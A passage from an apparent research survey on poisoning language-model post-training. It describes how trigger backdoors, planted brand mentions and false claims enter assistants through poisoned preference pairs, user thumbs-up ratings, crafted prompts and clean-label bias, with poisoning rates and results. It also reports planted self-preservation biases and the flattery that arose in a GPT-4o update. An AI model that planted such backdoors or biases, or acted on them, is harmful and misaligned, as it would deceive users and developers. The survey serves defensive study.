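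The attacker submits nothing new during reinforcement learning. The policy must produce a harmful answer among its own samples before any reward can reinforce it. Even then, the answer earns a high score only on a prompt with the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, that is one prompt in 200. Harmful answers lose reward on the other 199, and a policy that doesn't yet respond differently to the trigger probably learns to avoid them on the triggered prompt too. The reward on that prompt is also weak, because the reward model scores harmful and harmless answers almost the same there.

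Rando and Tramèr point out that more poison helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident and giving the policy more triggered prompts to train on. They also suggest that the training procedure resists small amounts of poison because it already has to handle honest disagreement between labellers.

Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy, so the policy also trains on prompts that contain the trigger. If the developer used fresh prompts for reinforcement learning, the trigger would never appear at that stage, and the reversed part of the reward model would not affect training.

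Two changes made an attack that poisoned 3% of the data work. The first was running reinforcement learning over the prompts twice instead of once. The second was poisoning only the most harmful conversations about a single topic, murder, though the resulting backdoor seldom worked on other topics. When enough of the data is poisoned, reinforcement learning can also extend a backdoor to unseen prompts. Models tuned with PPO applied the backdoor to such prompts, while models that only imitated the poisoned answers did not, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

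### Three kinds of injected pair

Baumgärtner and colleagues attacked without a trigger. They wanted the assistant to mention a chosen target, such as Pfizer, Shell or refugees, in a chosen tone when it answered ordinary prompts. A language model rewrote preferred answers from the dataset to include the mention, and the researchers discarded any rewrite more than one and a half times as long as the original. They then injected three kinds of pair:

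| Marked as preferred | Marked as rejected | What the pair teaches | Added to SHP | Added to HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the wanted mention | Original rejected answer | Mentioning the target is good | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Answer with the wanted mention | Answer that mentions the target in the opposite tone | The tone matters | 750 | 500 |
| Original rejected answer | Answer that mentions the target in the opposite tone | The wrong tone is worse than no mention | 750 | 500 |

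None of these pairs compares the wanted mention with an answer that people had preferred. Even so, the poisoned reward models chose the mention in about 88% of such comparisons on HH-RLHF, while a clean reward model chose it in 22%. On SHP, the poisoned models chose it in 90% and the clean model in 65%. The clean SHP model therefore already favoured the machine-written rewrites over most Reddit answers, so poisoning had less room to raise the rate. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% on both datasets.

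A policy with 11 billion parameters then went through the three rounds of best-of-32 selection described earlier. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of answers with the wanted mention kept rising and reached at least 10% after the third round. Of the 24 attacks, which covered six targets, two tones and two datasets, 18 succeeded. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the 12 attempts at praise, the wanted mention finally appeared in the top-scoring answer to at least 95% of test prompts. No attempt at criticism came close to that, and five ended at 3% or less.

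A 95% rate may be higher than an attacker wants, because an assistant that mentions Shell in response to almost any question will soon attract attention. Baumgärtner and colleagues concede that their attack can overshoot in this way.

### Two thresholds, and the case for separate data

In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model ranked an answer with the wanted mention above the original preferred answer at least 82.8% of the time. The exception was criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, where the figure was 71.4% and the mention still reached 11.2% of answers. Every attack also succeeded if more than 5.3% of the policy's samples already contained the wanted mention before the first round of selection, when the policy had only been trained to imitate preferred answers.

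Both figures are plausible given best-of-32 selection. A mention with a 5.3% chance per sample appears at least once in 32 samples about 82% of the time, as calculated earlier, so on most prompts the reward model has a sample with the mention to select. But it must also score that sample above the other 31, which is much harder than scoring it above one typical answer.

Both thresholds come from runs with poison in both stages. From them, Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that poisoning the reward data alone would probably work only for a target that the clean policy already mentions in more than 5.3% of its samples, such as a very common name. They infer that poisoning the imitation data alone would work only if the reward model happened to favour the mention.

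Baumgärtner and colleagues simulated the second case by having a clean reward model choose among the answers that the fully poisoned policy had written in each round. After the imitation stage and the first round, it picked few of the mentions the attacker wanted, even though they were available. It picked many only in later rounds, when most of the samples contained them. A real run would probably have been safer still, since a clean reward model would have discarded most of the mentions in the first round and kept them from becoming the majority. On this evidence, the researchers recommend taking the data for the two stages from different sources, or at least training the reward model on trusted data.

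Actual training runs support the same conclusion for DPO. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the imitation data planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time with the trigger and almost never without it. DPO on clean preference pairs then deactivated the backdoor. Afterward, a clean reward model gave answers with and without the trigger the same spread of scores.

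### Why one attack faded and the other grew

In both experiments the reward model was easy to poison. How strongly the policy then picked up the attacker's preference depended on how often it already produced the wanted behaviour and how many chances it had to repeat it. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack gave the policy far more chances because it used no trigger. Their policy could earn reward for the mention on every prompt, whereas Rando and Tramèr's could earn reward for harm on only 5% of prompts at a 5% poisoning rate.

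The attacks also had different goals. A helpful answer can include praise for a company, so the honest data do little to discourage that praise. But honest labellers in a harmlessness dataset mark down harmful answers, so the backdoored policy has to give or avoid such answers depending on one detail of the prompt. The algorithms also differed, since Baumgärtner and colleagues ran three rounds of best-of-32 selection, while Rando and Tramèr mostly ran PPO for one pass through the prompts.

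Neither group ran the other's attack, so we can't tell from their results which of these differences matters most. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect PPO to be vulnerable too, but did not test it. Their six failures show that best-of-N selection doesn't amplify everything an attacker plants.

Imitation probably explains much of the gap. In both experiments the starting policy had imitated poisoned answers, but only the mentions carried over readily to new prompts. In *POISONBENCH*, a benchmark of preference poisoning, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) planted mentions of a target at either the imitation stage or the DPO stage. The figures below show the percentage-point rise in mentions when the trigger is present, averaged over four targets.

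| Model | Poison in the DPO stage | Poison in the imitation stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 3.6 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 95.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 81.9 | 96.7 |

Clean imitation data therefore protected Phi-2 well but Qwen 1.5 14B very little. Using separate data for the two stages may help, but a developer can't rely on it if the preference pairs are poisoned.

### Dose and response

Fu and colleagues tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For the attack just described they poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF, or about 4,800 of its 160,800 training pairs. Each poisoned pair had a trigger in the prompt and a preferred answer that a language model had rewritten to mention the target. For some models they also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the results:

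log f = a · r + b

Here f is the share of answers that mention the target, r is the poisoning rate as a fraction, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and target. The logarithm of f rises linearly with r, so f grows exponentially. For Llama 3 8B and the carmaker Tesla, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41, so each extra percentage point of poisoning multiplies f by e^1.43, or about four.

Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially alter a model, but their equation supports this only at the upper end of the range. It predicts mentions of Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.07% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. The main experiment, also at 3%, found 5.7%, fairly close to the prediction.

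The fit is much worse elsewhere. For Qwen 1.5 14B and Tesla, the equation predicts mentions in about 6% of answers at a rate of 3%, but the figure in the main experiment was 65%. For Llama 3 8B and Donald Trump, it predicts an impossible frequency of 189%. Exponential growth has to level off as f approaches one, so the equation describes a trend and shouldn't be used to calculate a safe dose.

The choice of trigger mattered more than a change of a few percentage points in the share of poisoned data. With 3% of the data poisoned and only the trigger changed, the rate at which Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla rose by 5 percentage points with one trigger and 97 with another. Triggers that looked out of place in the conversation tended to work best, but they may also be easier for a person reading the data to spot.

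A backdoor can respond to triggers that the attacker never planted. In another test, every prompt stated the current year, and Fu and colleagues poisoned only the pairs dated 2024 or 2025. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for prompts dated 2020 to 2023 and 27 for the poisoned years. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year had appeared in training. Methods for finding triggers after training, covered later, therefore have to look for more than one exact string. However, rewording an ordinary trigger phrase removed most of its effect.

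Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average rise in mentions was 8 points for the smallest model, 31 for the 7B model, 78 for the 14B model and 54 for the 32B model. In the Yi 1.5 family, the rise was 2.3 points at 6B and 0.7 at 9B, and in Llama 2 it was 67 points at 7B and 12 at 13B. Fu and colleagues also ran a second attack, which lowered the quality of answers when a trigger was present. Its effect grew steadily with model size across all six Qwen 2.5 models.

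### Learning the preference without acting on it

DPO tunes the policy directly, so there is no second stage in which the poison could be lost, but the attack can still fail. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data that also raise a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use the data. In a DPO experiment, they poisoned 10% of a set of HH-RLHF pairs to train the assistant to criticise AI whenever a prompt was about AI, with the topic itself as the trigger.

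| Model | Critical answers before DPO | Critical answers after DPO | Poisoned pairs ranked as the attacker wanted, before | The same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1% | 30% | 6.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |

Both models learned the planted preference almost perfectly, but it seldom showed in their answers to new prompts. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that the DPO loss is responsible, because it depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers. Suppose a model would write the critical answer once in 10,000 attempts and the neutral one once in 100. Training can fit the label by making the neutral answer a thousand times rarer, at one in 100,000. The critical answer is then ten times as likely as the neutral one, but the model writes it no more often than before.

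When the same researchers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, their attacks succeeded 82–100% of the time at poisoning rates of 2–10%. They used different tasks and models and ran each configuration only once, but the gap is large and agrees with the imitation results from *POISONBENCH*. Pathmanathan and colleagues' 0.5% backdoor is still the strongest evidence that a small amount of poisoned data can work through DPO, and it depended on choosing the pairs well.

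Several other methods use the same kind of data as DPO with a different loss. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* (Baumann, 2024) applies Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO and three of these methods, KTO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), and questions the robustness of all four. Fu and colleagues measured how much a triggered attack lowered the helpfulness and harmlessness of Llama 2 7B under five objectives. The average drop was 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 with IPO, the smallest of the five. A version of DPO designed for noisy labels offered almost no protection in this test, with a drop of 28.6 points.

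### Share or count

A poisoning rate of 5% means 2,000 pairs in a dataset of 40,000 and 50,000 pairs in a dataset of a million. Collecting more honest data makes an attack harder if its success depends on the share of pairs that are poisoned, but not if it depends on the number.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, give a mathematical reason to expect that share matters. They assume a reward that is a weighted sum of features and an attacker who can construct a pair with any feature difference. Let ω be the weights the attacker wants, and let t be the reward gap that ω assigns to an injected pair. In training, the pair has weight 1/(1 + eᵗ), the probability of the opposite choice. Its pull on the model along the direction of ω is therefore

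pull of one injected pair = t/(1 + eᵗ), which is never more than about 0.28

A pair affects training most when its gap is about 1.3. A tiny gap gives the pair little effect, while a pair with a large gap already fits the target weights and so has almost no effect.

Let G be the total pull of the honest data (and of a small penalty on large weights) in the opposite direction. Training can converge to ω only if the injected pairs balance G, which takes at least G/0.28 of them. If 40,000 honest pairs each pull back by 0.01 on average, G is 400 and the attacker needs about 1,440 pairs. With 80,000 such honest pairs, the attacker needs twice as many, so the injected share of the data stays at roughly 3.5%. If the honest data already favour the attacker's goal, the attacker doesn't need to inject any pairs.

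This calculation is for one exact set of weights. Many different weights can produce nearly the same assistant, and an attacker can aim for whichever set requires the fewest injected pairs. For the general problem, Nika and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of pairs needed. The bound grows with the honest dataset, but the attacker may manage with fewer pairs. Their lower bound for DPO subtracts the size of the honest dataset, so it shrinks as the data grow and soon becomes uninformative. The theorems therefore don't establish that an attacker must inject more pairs into a larger dataset. They do show that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to reinforcement learning as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model.

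Experiments on other kinds of training data suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using larger datasets for larger models, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13B model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

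Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, and the amount of clean data made little difference. But they used supervised fine-tuning on example answers and did not test preference pairs, a reward model or DPO.

The two lines of work may be compatible. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model little evidence about what should follow it. In the calculation above, this means G is small and adding clean text barely raises it. An attacker who wants to change the assistant's answers to ordinary questions has to overcome every honest label on those questions, so G grows with the data. If this is right, the number of poisoned examples should matter more for backdoors, while their share of the data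 should matter more for attacks without a trigger. Reinforcement learning complicates this, because the share of prompts with the trigger also determines how much practice the policy gets on them.

Most of the preference experiments can't settle whether the share or the count of poisoned examples matters more. Rando and Tramèr varied the poisoning rate within a dataset of fixed size, as did Fu and colleagues, so share and count rose together. Hillel and colleagues did vary the amount of clean data, in an attack through user ratings that the next section describes. Rando and Tramèr also offer an indirect comparison, in which two passes at a 3% rate showed the policy more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5% (about 2,550 against 2,130) but produced a weaker backdoor. They take this as a sign that share matters more than count. But the 3% run also had fewer distinct poisoned prompts and a reward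 model that the attack had reversed less completely, and either difference could explain the result.

More clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models on examples that combined a task, a trigger and traces of an unwanted trait. In one experiment, the trait was answering in German, and a model trained only on poisoned lists of numbers never did so. When the researchers added clean lists to the poisoned ones, a backdoor emerged, and it grew stronger as they added more clean lists. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poison and almost vanished when the data were all clean or all poisoned.

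Their explanation is that the trigger and the task always occur together in training data that is all poison, so the data doesn't show which one the trait belongs to, and the model tends to learn to associate it with the task. Clean examples of the same task show the task without the trait, so the model learns to associate the trait with the trigger instead. Unrelated clean data didn't provide this contrast and weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data had a similar contrast, because they matched every poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that had no trigger.

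A preference dataset normally contains thousands of honest pairs that resemble the poisoned ones, so it could supply the same contrast. But Clarke and colleagues worked with fine-tuning examples, and it is an open question whether the effect occurs with preference pairs.

### Labels and labellers in a dataset of 40,000 pairs

The table below converts the main results into numbers of people, based on either 40 contractors who each supply 1,000 labels or users who each compare ten pairs of answers.

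| Result | Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | Contractors | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model slightly favours harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% | 200 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Assistant trained on Reddit data praises a target, no trigger | 1% | 400 | 0.4 | 40 |
| DPO-tuned assistants mention a target after a trigger (average rise of 1 to 82 points, depending on the model) | 3% | 1,200 | 1.2 | 120 |
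| Universal backdoor survives reinforcement learning | 5% | 2,000 | 2 | 200 |
| DPO-tuned assistants criticise AI in 7% or 30% of answers on the topic | 10% | 4,000 | 4 | 400 |

These figures are for an attacker who alters pairs within the 40,000. An attacker who adds pairs to 40,000 honest ones needs slightly more, 2,105 for a rate of 5% and 4,444 for 10%, because the additions enlarge the dataset.

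Some people in the table couldn't carry out the attack in question. A contractor who only ranks answers can't put a trigger in the prompt. The attacks that plant praise or criticism require someone to write the answers, which in practice means someone who contributes records to a public dataset. That person could produce 400 or even 4,000 pairs with little work by having a language model write them. Two contractors out of 40 who devote all their labels to the same backdoor would be a more serious conspiracy, and they would need a project that lets them write prompts and reuses those prompts for reinforcement learning.

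Rando and Tramèr planted their backdoor by poisoning 5% of a dataset about this size, or roughly 2,100 pairs, so it hardly matters here whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned pairs or their number. But if the same 40 contractors labeled 400,000 pairs, each would supply 10,000 labels. An attack that depends on share would then need 20,000 pairs and still require two contractors, while one that depends on number would need only one contractor to poison about a fifth of their labels.

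## Attackers who control only part of a record

The attackers in the previous section had to choose labels and also write prompts or answers in order to plant a backdoor or praise for a company. Most people who could tamper with an assistant's training have less control. A ChatGPT user can press the thumbs-up button but can't edit the answer above it. Someone who supplies answers for others to judge can't choose which answer wins, because honest labellers decide that. Both can still influence what they don't control, since the user's prompt affects what the model writes and the quality of a supplied answer affects how people label it.

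### Rating answers that the model wrote

A user who wants an assistant to repeat a false claim can rate only the assistant's own responses, which don't normally contain the claim. Hilel and colleagues solve this problem by wording a prompt so that the model states the falsehood on some attempts and answers accurately on others. The user gives the false statement a thumbs-up and may give the accurate one a thumbs-down. When the developer later tunes the model on these ratings along with everyone else's, the model becomes more likely to make the claim when people ask ordinary questions about the subject.

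The false answer must be neither rare nor certain. Suppose a prompt allows only two answers and the model gives the false one with probability p. The user can then rate it up on a fraction p of attempts. Each thumbs-up raises the log odds of the false answer, ln[p/(1 − p)], and the push is proportional to 1 − p, the derivative of ln p with respect to those log odds. At the start of training, KTO gives every thumbs-up the same weight, so

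average push per attempt ∝ p · (1 − p)

This is highest, at 0.25, when the model gives each answer half the time. It is about 0.01, or 25 times weaker, at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, for different reasons. At p = 0.01, the user needs about 100 attempts to get the answer once and rate it. At p = 0.99, the answer usually appears on the first attempt, but rating it up changes little because its probability is already close to 1.

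Thumbs-down ratings of the accurate answer double the push but don't change the best value of p. DPO has the same optimum because it learns from pairs, and the probability that two answers to one prompt differ is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p = 0.5 and is only 2% when p = 0.01.

The crafted prompt should also resemble the questions that other people ask, so that the change carries over to those questions. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Hilel and colleagues tested this with false facts about two invented creatures. They tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned. They then posed questions that each had one false and one healthy answer, and counted how often the model gave the false answer the higher probability.

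| What the attacker controlled | False answer more probable |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5% |
| Prompt and rating | 51% |
| Prompt and rating, with an ordinary question included in the prompt | 65% |
| Prompt, answer and rating | 97% |

Including the ordinary question added 14 points, which supports the idea that resemblance matters. The user wrote none of the answers but still achieved about two thirds of the increase that full control produced. Standard tests would probably miss the attack, since even full control over the poisoned records lowered the model's score on a short general knowledge benchmark only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

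### Adding honest ratings

It is still unsettled whether the share or the number of poisoned records matters more. The same version of the paper includes a relevant experiment, in which Hilel and colleagues planted four false financial headlines, including one about an emergency interest rate rise, and varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary ratings separately. They trained 240 models for each combination.

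| Ordinary ratings | No poisoned ratings | 1,000 poisoned ratings | Poisoning rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% | 33% | 58 points |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 9% | 41 points |

When there were five times as many ordinary ratings, the share of poisoned ratings fell by almost three quarters, but the attack kept about 70% of its effect. The number of poisoned ratings therefore seems to matter more than their share here, though the share clearly matters too.

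Dilution might work better in practice than it did in the test. The ordinary ratings came from a public dataset that Zephyr's developers had already used to train it, and they had nothing to do with the headlines, so they did almost nothing to counteract the attack. Real users who asked about interest rates and marked down the false headline would counteract it directly. But few users may ask about an obscure subject, and those who do may not know the right answer.

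Hilel and colleagues also trained the model to write code that skips a security check on web connections. After the attack, the model gave the insecure version a higher probability than the secure one in 53% of tests, up from 0–3% before it. They conclude that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to shift a model's behaviour, but this experiment used 2,000, or 40% of the training data.

### From choosing a claim to writing it

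Choosing between two supplied statements is easier for a model than stating a falsehood unprompted. In the DPO experiment described earlier, Wu, Hong and colleagues found that models could learn nearly all the planted preferences but seldom express them in new answers.

The revised version of *LLM Hypnosis*, which Hilel and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, added a test with open questions. GPT-4o read each answer and gave it two scores between 0 and 1, one for repeating the planted claim and one for subtler signs of influence, such as an unexplained negative tone. The combined score was

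0.7 × explicit score + 0.3 × subtle score

and an answer counted as poisoned at 0.4 or above. Subtle influence alone can contribute at most 0.3, so a successful attack had to make the model repeat the claim at least in part. That is a stricter test than the two-answer questions.

For the open questions, the researchers also made three passes through the training data instead of one and cut the learning rate to a fifth, to stop the model from collapsing under KTO. A difference between the two kinds of test could therefore come partly from the training. Most of the poisoning rates in the revised version were 10%, 30% or 40%.

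The first version tested only KTO. The revision repeated the basic experiments with DPO, using the same model and poisoning rates, and the effect persisted. The weakness is therefore unlikely to come from one loss function. But the experiments covered only a few false claims and one code flaw. Hilel and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may already filter out such ratings.

The rates are hard to apply to a commercial product. One persistent user could submit 200 ratings, which would be 10% of the data if the developer tuned on 2,000 ratings but only 0.02% if it tuned on a million. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share, it might still work at lower rates, but an experiment with at most 10,000 ordinary ratings can't show how low.

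### Supplying only the prompt

A developer may use people's prompts for reinforcement learning even if they never rate a response. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who controls only their own prompts. The attacker wants the assistant to become abusive whenever a prompt mentions a chosen name, such as a politician's.

The attack exploits mistakes in a reward model that the attacker has not tampered with. The reward model normally gives toxic answers low scores, but it fails to detect some of them and scores them highly. Chen and colleagues looked for prompts that lead to such answers when the prompt contains the trigger. They either selected prompts from existing text or optimised them with an algorithm, using small substitute models and no access to the target model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the target model for its own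 toxic answers.

Rando and Tramèr's backdoor was weakened because the policy first had to produce a harmful answer by itself. This attack avoids that obstacle because the prompt makes the policy produce one. Training the reward model on trusted data should help against poisoned comparisons, but it would not remove this vulnerability unless it also made the reward model better at recognising toxic text.

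Chen and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and measured the toxicity of its answers to 700 hostile comments. The table shows how much higher the average toxicity score was with the trigger than without it.

| Poisoning rate | Selected prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.5% | 226.9% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 36.2% |
| 10% | 39.6% | 37.1% |
| 20% | 157.4% | 79.4% |
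| 50% | 50.4% | 56.4% |

The score was highest at the smallest dose, where it rose from 0.078 to 0.254. The effect shrank when the attacker supplied five or fifty times as much poison, and the simplest explanation is that single training runs vary a lot. The paper's headline result of a large effect at 1% is therefore weak evidence about what another 1% attack would do.

The comparisons on smaller models are more informative because they include a model trained on clean prompts and one trained on randomly chosen prompts containing the trigger. Optimised prompts raised toxicity above the clean model's in all six combinations of model and dataset, but on one dataset the random prompts made a 1.3-billion-parameter model more toxic (0.256) than the optimised ones did (0.199). In two cases, a model trained on the selected prompts was less toxic than the one trained on clean prompts. The reward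 models were small classifiers for toxic text or sentiment, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack depends on how well the reward model detects toxicity.

They estimate that two to ten users could supply 1% of the prompts, based on InstructGPT's average of about 38 prompts per user and training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. For the largest of these sets, 1% is 200 prompts. OpenAI capped each account at 200 prompts for InstructGPT, so in principle a single customer could have supplied them all. Larger sets would require more accounts.

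### Honest labels on manipulated content

In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct and the attacker manipulates the content. Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The attacker adds an unusual phrase to reviews that are correctly labelled positive. If the classifier learns to associate the phrase with praise, adding it to a hostile review may make the classifier label that review positive.

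Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, explain why researchers generally consider clean-label poisoning, which leaves labels correct, harder than mislabelling. The rest of a positive review already accounts for its label, so training tends to give the attacker's phrase less weight, whereas in a mislabelled review only the phrase fits the label. But clean-label poison is harder to detect. *HalluProbe* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that process images and text, points out that filters looking for inconsistent labels are less effective when the labels are correct.

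People have to judge whether a label is still correct after a text has been altered. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), which covers attacks that use writing style as the trigger, human annotators labeled a sample of the altered texts. An attack counts as clean-label only if the annotators' labels match those in the dataset.

An attacker who can alter the answers but not the labels can still poison preference data. A preference label records which answer won but not why, so the attacker can add an unwanted trait to the better of two answers and let honest labellers choose it for its quality.

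A small example shows how such labels affect training. Each pair can be described by two numbers, how much better the preferred answer is and how much more of the unwanted trait it has. If every pair is (1, 1), each training step raises the reward for quality and for the trait equally, even though quality alone would explain every label. Pairs of (1, 0), where both answers or neither have the trait, raise only the reward for quality. Only pairs of (1, −1), where a better answer without the trait beats a worse one with it, lower the reward for the trait.

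### A bias attached to better answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose answers produce such pairs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing a common phrase with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't, about equally often. They then collected preference data using the standard procedure. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

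When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Even so, the keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 41.21% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. With human labellers, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. The dataset therefore contained almost none of the pairs needed to train a reward model to separate the keyword from quality. A reward model trained on it scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of comparisons between answers with similar content.

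Hahm and colleagues then measured how often the keyword appeared as they tuned the model or selected its best-scoring answers.

| Model and method | Biased answers at the start | Biased answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, PPO or DPO | 19.4% | Nearly 100% |
| Main model, best of 16 answers | 20% | 60% |
| No trigger phrase needed, best of 16 | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Weak link between keyword and quality, best of 16 | 11.0% | 33.2% |
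| Clean Qwen3-4B with the biased reward model, PPO | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Clean Llama-3.2-3B with the biased reward model, PPO | 11.0% | 15.0% |

The test prompts for PPO and DPO were a general sample, and many did not contain the trigger phrase. A final rate near 100% therefore means tuning spread the bias to prompts where the model had rarely shown it. Measured answer quality rose at the same time, so a developer who tracked only quality would have judged the training run successful.

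The last two rows separate the effect of the biased labels from the effect of the model that wrote the answers. Clean models, whose good answers didn't tend to contain the keyword, picked up some bias from the biased reward model, but far less than the main model did. Best-of-N selection amplified the main model's bias even when the researchers scored its answers with four independent reward models that gave lower scores to answers with the keyword in matched comparisons. Those reward models chose the better answers, which contained the keyword. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias did not grow.

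After testing a harmless keyword, Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other biases, and all of them grew. Three were political (populism, militarism and claims that one gender is superior), three promoted brands, and three concerned goals such as the model's self-preservation.

They also mixed a small share of these pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data. At 5%, the bias grew about as much under best-of-N selection as it had with the fully biased dataset. That share is similar to the poisoning rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor survived reinforcement learning, but here every label could be honest.

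Hahm and colleagues describe how the model under training can exploit the weakness through its own outputs, and they leave open whether the link between bias and quality arises in ordinary training. An outside attacker would have to create that link, most plausibly by publishing a manipulated starting model or by contributing example answers for imitation. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) note that instruction-tuning datasets contain examples submitted by users, and they found that filtering gave only moderate protection. A person who adds pairs to a public preference dataset could also write good answers with the bias and poor ones without it, then leave the labelling to others.

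Hahm and colleagues tried to detect the problem by sampling 512 answers to a prompt and checking whether they formed two clusters with different rewards. The test helped identify the trigger, since the trigger phrase was the most common word pair in the prompts it flagged, but its false positive rate of 56% was too high for practical use. Three reward models designed to resist misleading features did not solve the problem either. Under PPO, two of them limited the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, but the tuned models beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With the third, the bias appeared in 100% of answers, and the tuned model won more than 90% of the time. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model reduced the bias by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

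### User ratings in a deployed assistant

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, described earlier, shows that ordinary users' ratings can affect a product without an attacker. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changing how much each signal counts can reverse what a model learns, even if the signals themselves stay the same. In an invented example, flattery scores −1 on the primary signal and +2 on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.4, and training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is +0.2, and training encourages it. The example illustrates OpenAI's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

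Unlike the labellers in *Alignment Tampering*, who disliked the keyword and chose the answers for their quality, some ChatGPT users probably liked being agreed with. More careful rating by ChatGPT users would help only if they judged answers by something other than how pleasant they were to read.

The review before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. If a bias in user ratings enters training, the resulting model is likely to pass a trial that counts user ratings. An attacker with only a few accounts would have less influence on such a trial, but the trial would offer little protection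 against a trait that most users enjoy or don't notice.

OpenAI did not give up on ratings afterwards. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise how it collects feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it still described the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. Neither statement discusses deliberate manipulation of ratings.

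The 2026 training summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic still list user feedback as a possible source but don't disclose how much a single account can contribute or how much weight the ratings get. An outsider would need those figures to judge whether Hilel and colleagues' attack could work on a current product. Hilel and colleagues say they contacted major providers about the attack.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case of deliberate poisoning of the ratings or comparisons behind a deployed assistant. The attacks in this section were all on models that the researchers trained themselves. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a malicious thumbs-up looks the same as an honest one and companies rarely publish what they find in their feedback data.

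## Why poison can harm one group and spare the rest

An attacker may want an assistant to treat one group of people worse, for example by refusing their reasonable questions, while behaving normally with everyone else. This can take very little poison, because a small share of the whole dataset can be a large share of the records about that group. If records about the group make up 2% of the dataset, an attacker can poison 20% of them by poisoning only 0.4% of the dataset. Researchers studied the consequences in classifiers, where they could count each group's errors separately.

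### Picking a group and making the poison

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, defined the attack by two quantities:

target damage = rise in the error rate on the chosen group

collateral damage = rise in the error rate on everyone else

The attacker wants to do a lot of harm to the targeted group and little to everyone else. In this set-up, the attacker can add records but can't change existing ones, and has a separate sample of similar data instead of the training set.

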